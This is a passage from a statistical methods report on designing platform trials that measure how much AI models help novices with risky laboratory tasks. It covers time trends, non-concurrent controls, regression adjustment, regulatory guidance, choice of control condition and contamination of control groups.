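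A third possible change is in who is left to recruit. Most of the studies in the interviews found participants through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches, so the mix of participants depends partly on which groups the team has already recruited from. The keenest biology novices at a local university, for example, can join only once. Another cause is specific to platform trials. In *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023) point out that a new treatment, or the publication of early results, may attract different people from those who came before. Someone who would not have volunteered for a trial of last year's chatbots may volunteer for a chance to use an unreleased one. Because assignment is random, the success rates of all the open arms would probably move together, though some kinds of people may benefit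 more from a model than others.

Staff also improve with practice. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* (Lee and Wason, 2020) lists a learning curve among trial personnel as one cause of trends. In a laboratory trial like Active Site's, staff who have run the sessions several times would presumably set up equipment faster and explain the tasks more clearly. That should help every arm. It might help controls more if the clearer explanations cover something the model would have told its users anyway, but this is a guess. Active Site avoided this problem by running its participants as a single batch.

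Grading may also change over time. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a liver disease trial in which doctors judge success from tissue samples and may not judge consistently over time. In an uplift trial, the risk is greater for written plans that experts mark than for laboratory results such as whether cells grew. If graders do not know who had the model, as at Active Site, a change in their strictness should affect every arm. A platform can limit changes in grading by fixing the scoring rules in its master protocol. It can also keep early participants' work and have graders mark some of it again, mixed in with new work.

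The same paper describes a subtler effect of participants' expectations. In depression trials, patients on placebo often improve because they hope they have received a drug. That hope may grow when a promising drug joins the platform or when the chance of getting placebo falls. Participants in an uplift trial know whether they have a model, so controls could instead lose motivation when other participants have a famous new chatbot. The control group would then do worse over time, and pooling earlier controls with current ones would hide real uplift.

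The evidence for these changes is uneven. It comes from practitioners' testimony for the first two and from analogy with medicine for the others, and neither provides an estimate of d.

### A change in care during RECOVERY

In the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone lowered the death rate among patients on ventilators by about 12 percentage points, and the drug became part of usual care in June 2020. If every later control patient on a ventilator received it and nothing else changed, the death rate among those controls would fall by about the same amount.

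Suppose the team had compared ventilated patients on colchicine, which joined the trial that November, with ventilated controls, half of them recruited in the spring. By the formula, a drug with no effect would have appeared to cut the death rate by 6 points, more than twice the 2.8-point difference in the overall dexamethasone comparison. RECOVERY avoided this error by using only concurrent controls. For patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, the same change in care would have shifted the death rate by only about 3 points, so the size of a trend also depends on who is in the trial.

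The 12-point figure is inferred from the effect of one drug, and other things were changing too. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quoted an FDA official who pointed out that the virus itself could change in ways that affected the death rate. But researchers at least knew the cause and date of the 12-point change. An uplift team may know neither if the tools its controls use improve a little each month.

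### What the extra controls are worth

Lee and Wason simulated a trial that starts with one treatment and a control group, planned for 550 patients each. A second treatment joins after a quarter, half or three-quarters of the controls have been recruited. Outcomes improve over the trial by 2% to 8% of a standard deviation, either gradually or in one step when the second treatment enters. They ran each scenario 100,000 times and compared several ways of analysing the second treatment.

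With an 8% step and simple pooling, the largest error in the estimated effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which matches the formula (8% times three-quarters). The trial was designed to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, so a treatment that did nothing could appear to have 40% of that effect. A gradual improvement of the same total size caused an error half as large.

These errors increased the type I error rate (the chance of a false positive), most of all when the second treatment entered late and the trend was strong. In the worst case, with 550 patients in each group, the rate is about 26% by a standard calculation, instead of the planned 5%. Lee and Wason note that when outcomes get worse over the trial, both the type I error rate and the power fall below their planned levels.

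Early controls can also improve the estimate. If there is no trend, they make it more precise, and the gain is larger the later the new treatment enters, because there are more early controls for each concurrent one. When 90% of the controls had joined before the new arm opened, and that arm was as large as the remaining control group, including the early controls reduced the variance by nearly 30%. With a small trend, the estimate that included early controls was biased but still closer to the truth on average than the estimate from concurrent controls alone.

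Pooling also gives a slightly smaller typical error in the example with 80 early and 40 later controls, despite its large trend. If the true success rate is 12%, the rate observed among the 40 later controls will typically be off by about 5 points. The pooled rate is 4 points too low on average, but it varies much less by chance, so its typical error is about 4.7 points. With ten times as many people in every group, the rate among later controls is typically off by only 1.6 points, while the pooled rate is still off by about 4. Early controls are therefore most useful in trials that are too small to give precise results anyway.

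The type I error rate stays at its planned level only if control performance barely changes over time. Lee and Wason put the limit at 0.5% of a standard deviation, which is about 0.12 percentage points at the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's control arm. Checking that control performance had moved by less than that would take hundreds of thousands of control participants in each period. The 6-point shift in the example is about 25% of a standard deviation, three times the strongest trend in the simulations.

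Lee and Wason advise planning phase III trials, the large trials that normally determine whether a drug is approved, as if only concurrent controls will count. They also suggest analysing the results with and without the earlier controls and comparing the two. Planning for concurrent controls alone seems right for an uplift trial that will inform a release decision. A smaller study used only to choose which models get a full test could reasonably accept some bias in return for precision.

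### What regulators advise

Regulators have mostly advised against using earlier controls for a trial's main result. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Provides Much Needed Guidance on Master Protocols for COVID-19 Drugs* (2021), a law firm's summary, quotes the FDA's warning that in Covid-19 trials "a high potential exists for confounding" when treated patients and controls did not enter at the same time. (Confounding means mistaking the effect of something else, here the passage of time, for the effect of the treatment.)

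That guidance was unusual in taking a position. For their 2023 review, Bofill Roig and colleagues searched the websites of the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in May 2021 and found 37 guidelines that dealt with historical, external or non-concurrent controls. Only four were about platform trials. All four raised the problem of drift over time, but only the Covid-19 guidance clearly opposed non-concurrent controls. Most of the others concerned external controls, meaning patients from outside the trial, such as those in an older study. Thirty of the 37 raised doubts about whether such patients were comparable, and 12 considered them acceptable for rare diseases.

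According to the review, early controls from the same platform are safer than external ones. They entered under the same protocol, staff measured them in the same way, and nobody picked them from several data sets to favour a particular result. The organisers also know when care changed during the trial. Changes in care and trends with unknown causes are still a risk. Bofill Roig and colleagues suggest that early controls may be more acceptable when the expected effect is large, the outcome is objective and the disease is stable over time. An uplift trial with laboratory tasks has an objective outcome, but it is unlikely to meet the other two conditions.

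EMA's position is less settled. In May 2022, in its answers to common questions about complex trials, it warned that non-concurrent controls could make results hard to interpret and advised companies to consult regulators early. Its *Concept paper on platform trials* opened a consultation in November 2022. At that time, EMA planned to draft a paper covering non-concurrent controls by March 2024, but warned that it might take longer.

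The FDA's June 2026 draft, which replaces one from December 2023, is the most detailed of these documents, though it is not binding. The FDA says the main comparison should generally include only concurrently eligible controls, particularly in a long trial or where care is changing quickly, because trends over time can bias results even when analysts try to adjust for them. It also says a shared control group still saves a good deal under this rule, though only for arms that overlap.

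The FDA may accept earlier controls in "rare circumstances", such as early exploratory trials and rare diseases with too few patients. A company that wants to use them should discuss this with the agency early in planning and reach agreement before the trial starts, so that it can't add them after seeing how its concurrent controls did. The FDA wants to know how many early controls the company would include, how much earlier than the new drug they joined the trial, and how likely it is that conditions changed in between. It also expects the trial to follow uniform procedures, to record participant characteristics that affect the outcome, and to include a second analysis that relies on concurrent controls alone or gives them more weight.

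An uplift platform could follow most of this advice. Its master protocol would keep procedures uniform, and the team could commit to an analysis before each model enters. It would be harder to show that conditions are unlikely to have changed, since the interviewees expect them to change. A second analysis is worth doing but may be inconclusive. In the example, the pooled analysis estimates that model B adds 4 points, and the concurrent analysis estimates that it adds nothing. But the concurrent analysis has only 40 people in each of its two groups, so its 95% interval extends roughly 14 points either side of zero and is compatible with both estimates.

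## Can statistical adjustment correct for changes over time?

A regression can correct for a change over time if the change is the same in every arm and if an older arm stays open for a while after the new one joins. Statisticians have worked out the method in detail for drug trials. It is less reliable in an uplift trial, because people with an AI model may improve at a different rate from people without one, in which case the correction would introduce an error.

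### The period-adjusted regression

Analysts first divide the trial into periods, starting a new one whenever an arm opens or closes. They then fit a regression, which expresses each participant's expected result as a sum:

expected result = baseline + arm effect + period effect

The baseline is the control group's average in the first period. Each AI model has one arm effect, its uplift, and each later period has one period effect, the change since the trial began. For someone who used model B in period 2, the expected result is the baseline plus B's uplift plus the period 2 effect. The analysts choose the values that best fit everyone's results, including those of people who used other models.

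Results from those other participants let analysts use the early controls. In the earlier example, 6% of early controls and 12% of later ones succeeded, and pooling them made a useless model B appear to add 4 points. Suppose model A, which was tested in both periods, also has no effect, so its users' success rate rises from 6% to 12% too. Model A did not change, so the 6-point rise must come from something else, and the analysts can add 6 points to the early controls' rate. This brings it to 12%, the same as the later controls' rate, and model B's estimated uplift is correctly zero.

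Model A is the overlapping arm. Without it, the analysts could only estimate the change in conditions by comparing early controls with later ones. Correcting the early controls by that difference would make their average equal to the later controls' average, so they would add no information. In their 2022 paper on time trends, Bofill Roig and colleagues found that a regression fitted only to the control group and the new arm brings no relevant gain in power.

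### How much the early controls are worth

The correction makes the early controls less informative, because it brings in the chance variation of model A's users in both periods. Let c₁ and c₂ be the numbers of control participants in periods 1 and 2, and a₁ and a₂ the numbers of people using model A. The corrected average combines three separate averages (early controls, early users of A, later users of A), so its variance is:

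s² × (1/c₁ + 1/a₁ + 1/a₂)

A group of n concurrent controls has a variance of s²/n. The early controls are therefore worth this many concurrent ones:

1 / (1/c₁ + 1/a₁ + 1/a₂)

With 80 people per group in period 1 and 40 per group in period 2, the 80 early controls add as much information after adjustment as 20 concurrent controls would. Model B is therefore compared with the equivalent of 60 controls instead of 40, and the early controls get a third of the weight in the control estimate. Simple pooling looks much more efficient because it counts all 80 early controls in full.

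Bofill Roig and colleagues derived the same weight and showed that it equals the reduction in the variance of the control estimate, which is one third in this example. If model A's arm is always the same size as the control group, the weight cannot exceed one half, no matter how many early controls there are.

### When the correction works

Bofill Roig and colleagues proved that the estimate for the new arm is unbiased if the trend is the same in every arm and additive on the scale of the regression. The trend can have any shape, such as a steady rise, a jump, or a rise and fall within a period, even though the regression has only one number for each period.

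Keeping the false positive rate (type I error) at its planned level takes slightly more care. For a yes-or-no outcome, the test is valid in large samples whatever the shape of the trend. For a continuous outcome such as a score, results may vary more in one period than in another, and a regression that assumes equal variance can then produce too many false positives. Analysts can allow for a different variance in each period, or the trial can use block randomisation, which assigns people in small batches with a fixed number for each arm, so that every arm recruits at the same pace.

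The team checked this by simulating each scenario 100,000 times. The control group and arm A each had 125 people in each of two periods, and arm B had 250 people, all in period 2. The true effect was either zero or a quarter of a standard deviation, and the tests were one-sided with a target type I error rate of 2.5%. When all the arms shared a trend, the period-adjusted regression was unbiased and kept the type I error rate at 2.5%, whether the trend was a step, a straight line or a rise followed by a fall.

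The period-adjusted regression also had more power than an analysis with concurrent controls alone. For these group sizes, the standard formula gives 63% power with concurrent controls, 71% with the regression and 80% with simple pooling (if nothing changes over time). So the regression recovers about half of the power that the team would lose by discarding the early controls. The gain was smaller in simulations where arm A closed before the end of the trial, because the arms overlapped less.

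When the trend in arm A differed from the trend in the control group, the type I error rate was no longer guaranteed to stay at the planned 2.5%. In one set of simulations, the control average rose by 0.1 standard deviations between periods. If arm A improved by less than that, the error rate could pass 5%. If arm A improved by much more, the rate fell below 1% and the trial lost power. With a yes-or-no outcome and a harmful treatment A, the rate exceeded 10%.

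The regression can include an extra term that gives arm A its own trend. That restores the type I error rate, but the early controls then contribute nothing to the estimate of B's effect.

### The same trend on which scale?

Analysts normally model success rates with logistic regression, which works with odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A trend that is equal on this scale multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. When the control group's success rate goes from 6% to 12%, its odds a little more than double. If 20% of model A's users succeeded in period 1, the same multiplication would raise their success rate to about 35%, whereas an equal gain in percentage points would raise it only to 26%.

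Bofill Roig and colleagues also simulated a trial in which the control group and an effective arm A gained the same number of percentage points, and the logistic regression did not keep the type I error rate at 2.5%. An uplift team would have to choose the scale before the trial, with little evidence about how a better search engine or clearer instructions change the success rates of people who start from different levels.

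Tests with a maximum score have a similar problem. If model A's users already score close to the maximum, they have less room to improve than the controls do, and the regression will tend to overstate B's uplift.

### Smoother trends and random effects

The period-adjusted regression treats each period as a single block, even if it lasts many months. Analysts have tried to gain power by modeling the trend more closely. The simplest way is to assume a straight line, but this fails when the real trend is not straight. In Lee and Wason's simulations, when the trend was a sudden step, a straight-line correction removed only about half of the error from simple pooling, while period terms removed practically all of it.

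Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials*, compared more flexible methods in simulated trials with up to ten treatment arms. A spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, controlled type I error when the trend was gradual but not when it jumped. It had only marginally more power than the period-adjusted regression. Dividing the trial into equal stretches of time sometimes increased power, but with a stepwise trend, each stretch had to contain fewer than 50 people to keep the error rate at its planned level.

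Mixed models did worse because they treat the period effects as random draws from a common distribution, which pulls each estimated period effect towards zero. They therefore correct for only part of a real trend, and in the simulations they kept to the planned type I error rate only when there was no trend. A version that keeps ordinary period effects and lets each arm deviate from them at random reduced the damage from unequal trends but did not eliminate it.

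The same paper includes a test on real patient data. A trial of the drug tilavonemab recruited people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease, between 2017 and 2019. Krotka and colleagues treated the higher-dose arm as if it had opened in June 2018, and compared it with placebo on disease severity at enrolment, before anyone had taken the drug, so any true difference was zero. Because later recruits were less ill, simply pooling earlier and later placebo patients gave a difference of −1.70 points. Using only concurrent controls gave −0.41, and the period-adjusted regression gave −0.01.

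The last figure is partly luck, since all the estimates had standard errors of about 2 points and were compatible with zero. The variance was only about 13% lower than with concurrent controls alone. The drift also largely disappeared when the team measured each patient's change from their own starting score. An uplift trial could measure participants' skills before they start, which would account for a shift in who volunteers but not for a change in the tools they use.

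### The "time machine"

Berry Consultants, a firm that designs adaptive trials, promotes a Bayesian version of the same idea. The firm's *The Role of the Time Machine in Adaptive Platform Trials* (2025) traces it to a method for comparing athletes of different eras. Babe Ruth and Hank Aaron never played in the same season, but a chain of players with overlapping careers connects them. A statistician can use this chain to estimate how Aaron would have done in 1920. In a platform trial, successive treatments overlap in the same way, and the control group continues throughout.

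The time machine divides the trial into short intervals, for example of three months, and estimates an effect for each. Unlike the period-adjusted regression, it assumes that neighbouring intervals are similar, so it smooths the estimates. The most recent data count most, and the weight of older data declines at a rate that depends on how much the arms overlap. Berry Consultants estimates that this method increases effective sample size by 20% to 50%. The firm has a commercial interest in such designs, but it is open about their main assumption, that differences between arms stay constant, and advises clients to also run an analysis with only concurrent controls. It suggests recruiting enough controls to give that analysis reasonable power.

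The time machine's performance depends on how much change the analysts expect beforehand. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations that varied this expectation in trials with three arms of 250 people. When the analysts allowed for large changes between intervals, the time machine generally kept to the planned type I error rate but had about the same power as the period-adjusted regression. When they expected small changes, power rose, but a strong upward trend then produced too many false positives. An uplift team knows little about how quickly conditions will change, so it would have to allow for large changes, which leaves little benefit over the simpler regression.

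The team also tested a method that ignores the other arms. It uses the early controls to predict results for the later ones, and gives that prediction less weight when the two groups' results differ. This limits the error from a trend over time but does not remove it. Settings strict enough to prevent any extra false positives also eliminate any gain in power.

One simulation was more encouraging for trials with many arms. It had ten arms, and the team drew each older arm's trend at random around the control group's trend. The period-adjusted regression kept to its planned error rate for the tenth arm, but only because the older arms' deviations went in both directions and averaged out. When the team gave two older arms the same deviation from the control group, the error was worse than when only one arm deviated.

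### When a term for each period is not enough

*Analysis of Nonconcurrent Controls in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Marschner and Schou, 2024) showed by simulation that adjusting for time can leave a bias when people who join during the same period have different options. Suppose two laboratories recruit equally in period 2, but a developer allows model B at only one of them. Controls succeed 10% of the time there and 20% of the time at the other laboratory. If B has no effect, 10% of its users succeed, while the average for all period 2 controls is 15%. A regression that adjusts only for period would therefore estimate that B lowers the success rate by 5 points.

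Marschner and Schou adjust for cohort instead of period, where a cohort is a group of participants who could all have been assigned to the same arms with the same probabilities. In the example, each laboratory's participants would form a separate cohort, and the false effect would disappear. Their method also divides the estimate for a new arm into a randomised part, from people who could have received either the new treatment or control, and an indirect part, from comparisons made through other arms. They recommend that a trial report both parts whenever it includes early controls, so that readers can see whether the two parts agree.

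A more basic objection comes from work on outcomes that measure how long something takes. *Causal Survival Analysis in Platform Trials with Non-Concurrent Controls* (2026), by D'Alessandro, Adhikari and Santacatterina, deals with how long Covid-19 patients took to recover. An uplift trial might similarly measure how many days a novice takes to grow cells, and some participants might not succeed before the trial ends.

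D'Alessandro and colleagues define the target population as people who could have received the new treatment. Early controls can help estimate that group's results only if controls of the same kind, enrolled on the same date, would recover at the same rate whether or not the new treatment was available to them. When the date alone determines which treatments are open, early and concurrent controls never share a date. To connect the two groups, analysts then need a formula for how recovery changes over time, and a wrong formula leads to bias.

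D'Alessandro and colleagues also studied doubly robust estimators, which combine a prediction of the outcome with the known chances of assignment and can stay accurate if one of the two is wrong. With these estimators, adding early controls brought essentially no gain in precision when the entry date determined which treatments were open. D'Alessandro and colleagues recommend using only concurrent controls and adjusting for participants' characteristics. Their finding does not contradict the gains that Bofill Roig and colleagues found, because the doubly robust estimators compare one treatment with control and do not use the trend in an overlapping arm. It does show that those gains depend on the regression's assumptions.

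### Do AI users and controls improve at the same rate?

The equal-trend condition is doubtful for AI because getting better at using chatbots mostly helps the people who have one. This table gives average scores out of 100 for a hypothetical trial with the same number of people in every cell.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 10 | 12 |
| Model A | 20 | 28 |
| Model B | not yet open | 28 |

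The true uplift from model B in period 2 is 28 − 12 = 16 points. The regression handles the early controls by adding the improvement among model A's users, which is 8 points, to their score of 10. This gives 18, although the controls' actual score in period 2 was 12. With equal cells, the early controls have a weight of one quarter, so the estimated control score in period 2 is:

¾ × 12 + ¼ × 18 = 13.5

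The reported uplift for B is then 28 − 13.5 = 14.5 points, which is 1.5 points too low. In general, the understatement is the weight of the early controls times the difference between the two trends, here ¼ × (8 − 2) = 1.5.

Simple pooling would have been closer than the regression. It gives a control score of 11 and an uplift of 17, which is 1 point too high, while the regression's estimate is 1.5 points too low. The regression also gives model A a single uplift of 13 points, the average of 10 in period 1 and 16 in period 2. This makes model B look 1.5 points more helpful than A, even though the two groups of users had the same score in period 2.

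If the figures were success rates instead of scores, a logistic regression would do better, because it applies a constant odds ratio, which gives a larger rise in points for people who start at 20% than for those who start at 10%. It would estimate the period 2 control rate at about 12.7% and B's uplift at about 15.3 points. This would halve the error but not remove it, because model A's users improved by more than a constant odds ratio would predict.

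More overlapping models would increase the understatement. If four older models were open in both periods, and the users of each improved by 8 points, the weight of the early controls would rise to 0.4 and the understatement to 2.4 points. The deviations would not cancel as they did in the ten-arm simulation, because better prompting raises scores in every AI arm.

The spread of AI into search engines would make the two trends differ in the opposite direction. In the earlier search engine example, the control group's rate rose from 6% to 12% while the rate for A's users stayed at 12%. With equal numbers of participants in each group and period, an ordinary linear regression estimates the period 2 control rate at 10.5%, so a model B that adds nothing appears to add 1.5 points. Both changes are likely to happen at once, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

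### Why a low estimate is worse

Statisticians often call a test conservative when it produces fewer false positives than planned. In drug trials this is usually the safer failure, because regulators want above all to avoid approving a drug that does not work. In a misuse test, a false positive leads the developer to add safeguards the model did not need or delay its release, and the developer can reverse either decision later. A false negative can lead to a release with too few safeguards, which is harder to undo because a developer can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) after publishing them.

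A small understatement matters most near a threshold. If a developer had decided to add safeguards at an uplift of 15 points, the reported uplift of 14.5 would not trigger them, even though model B's true uplift is 16. Analysts could reduce this risk by acting on the upper end of the confidence interval, but the regression lowers that end too, because it shifts the whole interval down and narrows it.

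Detecting unequal trends would help, but this usually isn't possible. Suppose each cell has 100 people and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The estimated difference between the two trends then has a standard error of 4 points, so an ordinary test would detect the true difference of 6 points only about a third of the time.

The regression has a smaller typical error than concurrent controls alone only if the true difference between the trends is less than one standard error of the estimated difference. A difference of one standard error would be statistically significant only about 17% of the time, so a trial's data are unlikely to show whether the trends are similar enough for the adjustment to help.

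Marschner and Schou recommend presenting the two parts separately, which at least shows the disagreement. In the example, the randomised comparison gives an uplift of 16 points and the indirect comparison, through model A, gives 10. The regression's 14.5 is their weighted average. A reader who saw both figures would know to ask why they differ, although with small groups chance alone could explain it.

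If the team measures AI skill at recruitment, as interviewees suggested, it could also include those measurements in the regression. This would help only if the regression allowed skill to have a larger effect for people with a model than for controls, and if the skill test measured what improves results.

### When the overlapping model leaves

The correction needs people who use model A after model B has opened. If the developer retires A before B joins, a₂ is zero, and the early controls add nothing, so the regression gives the same estimate as an analysis with concurrent controls alone. Krotka and colleagues simulated trials in which each treatment opened just as the one before it closed, and the regression had no more power than an analysis with concurrent controls. In their simulations with 250 people per arm, the gain in power was largest when a new arm opened after every 175 participants,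 which left time to build up early controls while still keeping a lot of overlap between arms.

A short overlap helps only a little. In the example with 80 people per group in period 1 and 40 in period 2, the early controls added as much information as 20 concurrent ones. If the developer withdrew model A after only 10 people had used it in period 2, the early controls would add only as much as 8.

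An unannounced update to model A can be worse than retiring it. If a developer improves A between the two periods, the regression treats the improvement among its users as a change over time and adds it to the early controls' scores. The table above would look the same if prompting skill had not changed and A's users had gained 6 of their 8 points from an update. The overlapping arm therefore has to use a fixed snapshot of the model that stays available from the first period until the new arm closes.

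Asking the developer to keep an old snapshot running only to link the periods is a poor use of participants. The formula for the early controls' worth shows that they are always worth fewer concurrent controls than the number of people who use the old model in period 2. In the example, 40 people must use model A in period 2 to make the early controls worth 20 concurrent controls. Assigning those 40 people to the control group instead would add 40 concurrent controls, with no assumption about trends. Overlap is useful only when model A is still recruiting for its own comparison, or when the team wants to compare A and B directly.

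The reason for closing an arm matters too. A developer's decision to retire a model has nothing to do with how the control group performed, so it reduces the benefit without biasing the estimate. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials with an interim analysis* (Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig, 2025) shows that closing model A because of an interim analysis can bias the estimate. Suppose the team looks at A's results when B joins and drops A if it seems useless. A then stays open mainly when the early controls happened to do badly or A's users happened to do well. The regression uses both groups to estimate the control score, so on average it underestimates that score and overestimates B's uplift.

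The error is small in the designs they studied. With 150 people per cell and a model A that has no effect and a 50% chance of being dropped, their formula gives an overstatement of about 0.02 standard deviations in the trials where A continues. That works out to a type I error rate of about 3.7% in those trials, up from 2.5%.

If the team closes an arm early only when it clearly succeeds, the bias reverses and the next model's uplift is underestimated. A misuse trial might well do this, since there is little reason to keep testing a model that is obviously dangerous. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig propose subtracting an estimate of the bias. In simulations, this removed most of the bias and still gave more power than concurrent controls alone, though a slight bias remained when A had about an even chance of continuing. Their correction also assumes equal trends.

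### The cost of concurrent controls alone

An uplift trial loses little precision by ignoring the early controls. In the schedule from the earlier calculation, the leading model changes every seven weeks, each arm recruits 320 people over eight weeks, and the control group grows at the same pace. Each arm therefore overlaps the next by one week, or 40 people. If results vary equally within every group, including the early controls through the period-adjusted regression adds as much precision for each new model as recruiting about 23 more controls alongside its 320 concurrent ones. Recruiting those 23 people instead would add about 4% to the roughly 600 people each new model already requires.

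A team loses more by ignoring early controls when arms overlap more. If each arm recruits for four months and a new one opens every two months, using the early controls is equivalent to adding about 49 controls for a typical new model. These figures assume equal trends, so they are the most a team could lose under this method.

At Active Site's average of 148 hours per participant, the 23 extra controls would add about 3,400 paid hours for each model. The seven-week schedule already requires about 280 new controls for each model, or about 41,000 paid hours.

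## What should the control group be allowed to use as AI tools spread?

Comparing a new model only with concurrent controls ensures that both groups worked during the same months, but the team still has to decide what the controls may use. A few years ago the obvious answer was the internet, but search engines now answer questions with AI-written text, and anyone can open a chatbot. The same model can appear to quadruple a novice's chance of success or to make almost no difference, depending on what the controls may use.

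### Total and added uplift

Suppose that 20% of a new model's users complete a laboratory task. The table gives invented success rates for four possible control groups, each large enough that random variation is negligible.

| What the control group may use | Control success rate | New model's uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet with all AI removed | 5% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| Ordinary internet, including AI answers in search results | 8% | 12 points | 2.5 |
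| The developer's previous model | 17% | 3 points | 1.2 |
| The best AI already public | 19% | 1 point | 1.05 |

The 15-point figure is the model's total uplift, its effect compared with a world without AI. A government can use it to decide whether models this capable call for new defences, such as stricter checks on orders of synthetic DNA. A developer can use it to decide whether such a model needs safeguards at all.

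The 1-point and 3-point figures are added uplift, the effect of one more model on people who already have AI. A comparison with the best public AI shows how much risk a release would add. If other companies' products already give novices nearly the same help, withholding this model does little to protect anyone. A comparison with the developer's previous model, which Anthropic has made in some of its own tests, shows whether the company can carry over its earlier risk assessment, but this is useful only if that assessment was done properly.

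Giving the control group the ordinary internet produces a figure somewhere in between. It estimates how much the model would help a person who searches the web but doesn't seek out a chatbot. That may be realistic for office workers, but someone determined to build a weapon would probably look for the best tool available.

The team also has to decide how to treat safety filters. If it compares an unfiltered new model with a public chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, some of the difference comes from the filters. To learn what a release would change, the team should compare the new model, with its planned safeguards, to the public AI that a malicious person could actually get, including models with downloadable weights. It should remove the filters from both if it wants to know whether the new model is more capable.

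Researchers often leave the choice of comparison vague. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a user gains over documents, search engines and "commodity software already available". In 2023, that definition would have described total uplift. Now that chatbots are commodity software, it could also describe added uplift. The paper recommends a control group that works without AI but with ordinary web search, which is ambiguous in the same way because ordinary web search now includes AI.

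Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend having the AI attempt the task alone, to check whether participants are doing more than passing on its answers. This needs no extra recruits, but it only works for written or computer-based tasks, since a chatbot can't do physical lab work.

### How small additions hide a large total

Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI, and each new leading model multiplies the previous one's success rate by 1.25. After eight releases the rate is about 30%, nearly six times the rate without AI. At the recent pace of one new leader every seven weeks, that takes a little over a year. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team. The eight releases together exceed that threshold, even though each one falls far short of it.

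Most trials would miss the individual steps too. Detecting the first step, from 5% to 6.25%, with 80% power would take more than 5,000 people in each group. Even the last step, from 24% to 30%, would take about 860. A developer that ran a trial of ordinary size at every release could report eight times in a row that its new model did not differ significantly from the previous one.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which require a team to show that any difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. This is a better standard than failing to find a significant difference, but the margins multiply across successive tests. If eight tests in a row each show that a new model multiplies success by at most 1.3 over the previous one, the total increase could still be about eightfold.

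The same thing can happen across companies. If each developer compares its model with the best one its competitors have released, each can correctly conclude that its own release changes little, while the public's total capability keeps rising.

One remedy is to report every result against a fixed reference point as well as the current one. Paskov and colleagues distinguish a study's control condition, the group used to measure an effect, from the baseline, the reference point for comparing effects across studies and years. Interviewees proposed standard sets of control tools for common settings and wanted each team to state which technology the AI is replacing. One pointed out that studies of AI coding assistants compared them with editors that already autocompleted lines of code, so the "without AI" condition still included some automated help.

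### Enforcing an AI-free control

Measuring total uplift requires a control group without AI, and researchers disagree about what that means in practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities in chemistry and biology. Its formal criteria cover benchmarks and not uplift studies, but an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them.

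According to McCaslin and colleagues, researchers usually give the control group basic internet access. Anthropic specified "2023 level online resources" to exclude the influence of AI. Because the ordinary internet of 2025 no longer matched that description, McCaslin and colleagues suggest keeping controls off certain search engines or websites. Researchers can easily block a chatbot's address, but no filter can reliably remove AI-written text from ordinary web pages.

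Contamination occurs when control participants benefit from AI tools they were meant to do without. It happens much more easily than in a drug trial, where patients on placebo can rarely get the experimental drug. A control participant can ask a chatbot at home and bring the answer to the laboratory the next day. Participants who know each other may also pass on advice that came from a model. Whether an act counts as contamination depends on the protocol. For example, reading an AI summary above the search results breaks the rules of an AI-free group but not those of a group allowed ordinary internet use.

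Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops, blocking sites across the whole network and monitoring what the control group does. Some also offered an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to using AI without losing pay. Such measures work best in supervised sessions and cannot stop someone using a phone at home. McCaslin and colleagues accept that researchers can't prevent every breach, and ask them to report their precautions and any notable breaches.

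McCaslin and colleagues suggest imitating a motivated attacker by paying bonuses for reaching milestones, but a bonus also gives controls a reason to cheat. Interviewees suggested paying people for following the rules as well as for finishing the task.

Some teams separate the groups by scheduling them at different times. A platform trial has to separate them by room or by hour of the day, because controls who worked in spring would not be concurrent with model users who worked in summer.

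### What contamination does to the estimate

Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with the new model, so the true uplift is 20 points. Now let 20% of the control group secretly use an equally good chatbot and benefit from it as much as the model's users do. The control group's success rate becomes:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

The trial reports an uplift of 16 points instead of 20, and a ratio of 2.1 instead of 3. In general, if a share q of the controls use AI that is as helpful as the model under test, the trial reports:

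observed uplift = (1 − q) × true uplift

Contamination therefore pulls the estimate towards zero, which in misuse testing makes a model look safer than it is. It also reduces statistical power. For 80% power, this trial would need about 60 people per group without contamination and about 100 with 20% contamination. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI. If no other controls used it and these four each gained the full benefit, contamination would have shrunk the estimate by about a twentieth, far less than the uncertainty from chance.

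Excluding control participants who cheated can replace one bias with another. Suppose the cheaters were the keenest participants and would have succeeded 20% of the time without help, against 7.5% for everyone else. Excluding them leaves a control group with a 7.5% success rate, while the model's arm keeps its keen participants and has a 30% success rate. The estimated uplift is 22.5 percentage points, which is too high.

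*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis, which counts everyone in their assigned group. As a check, the team can estimate the effect among people who follow their assignment. In the example, it would divide the 16 points by the difference in AI use between the groups (100% minus 20%, or 80%) to get the true 20 points.

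This correction depends on knowing how many people cheated and how much cheating helped them. If only half of the cheaters admit it, the team divides by 0.9 and gets 17.8 points. If the cheaters used a weaker chatbot that raised their success by only 10 points, the observed uplift is 18 points, and dividing by 0.8 gives 22.5. A careful team would report the uncorrected estimate alongside a range of corrected ones.

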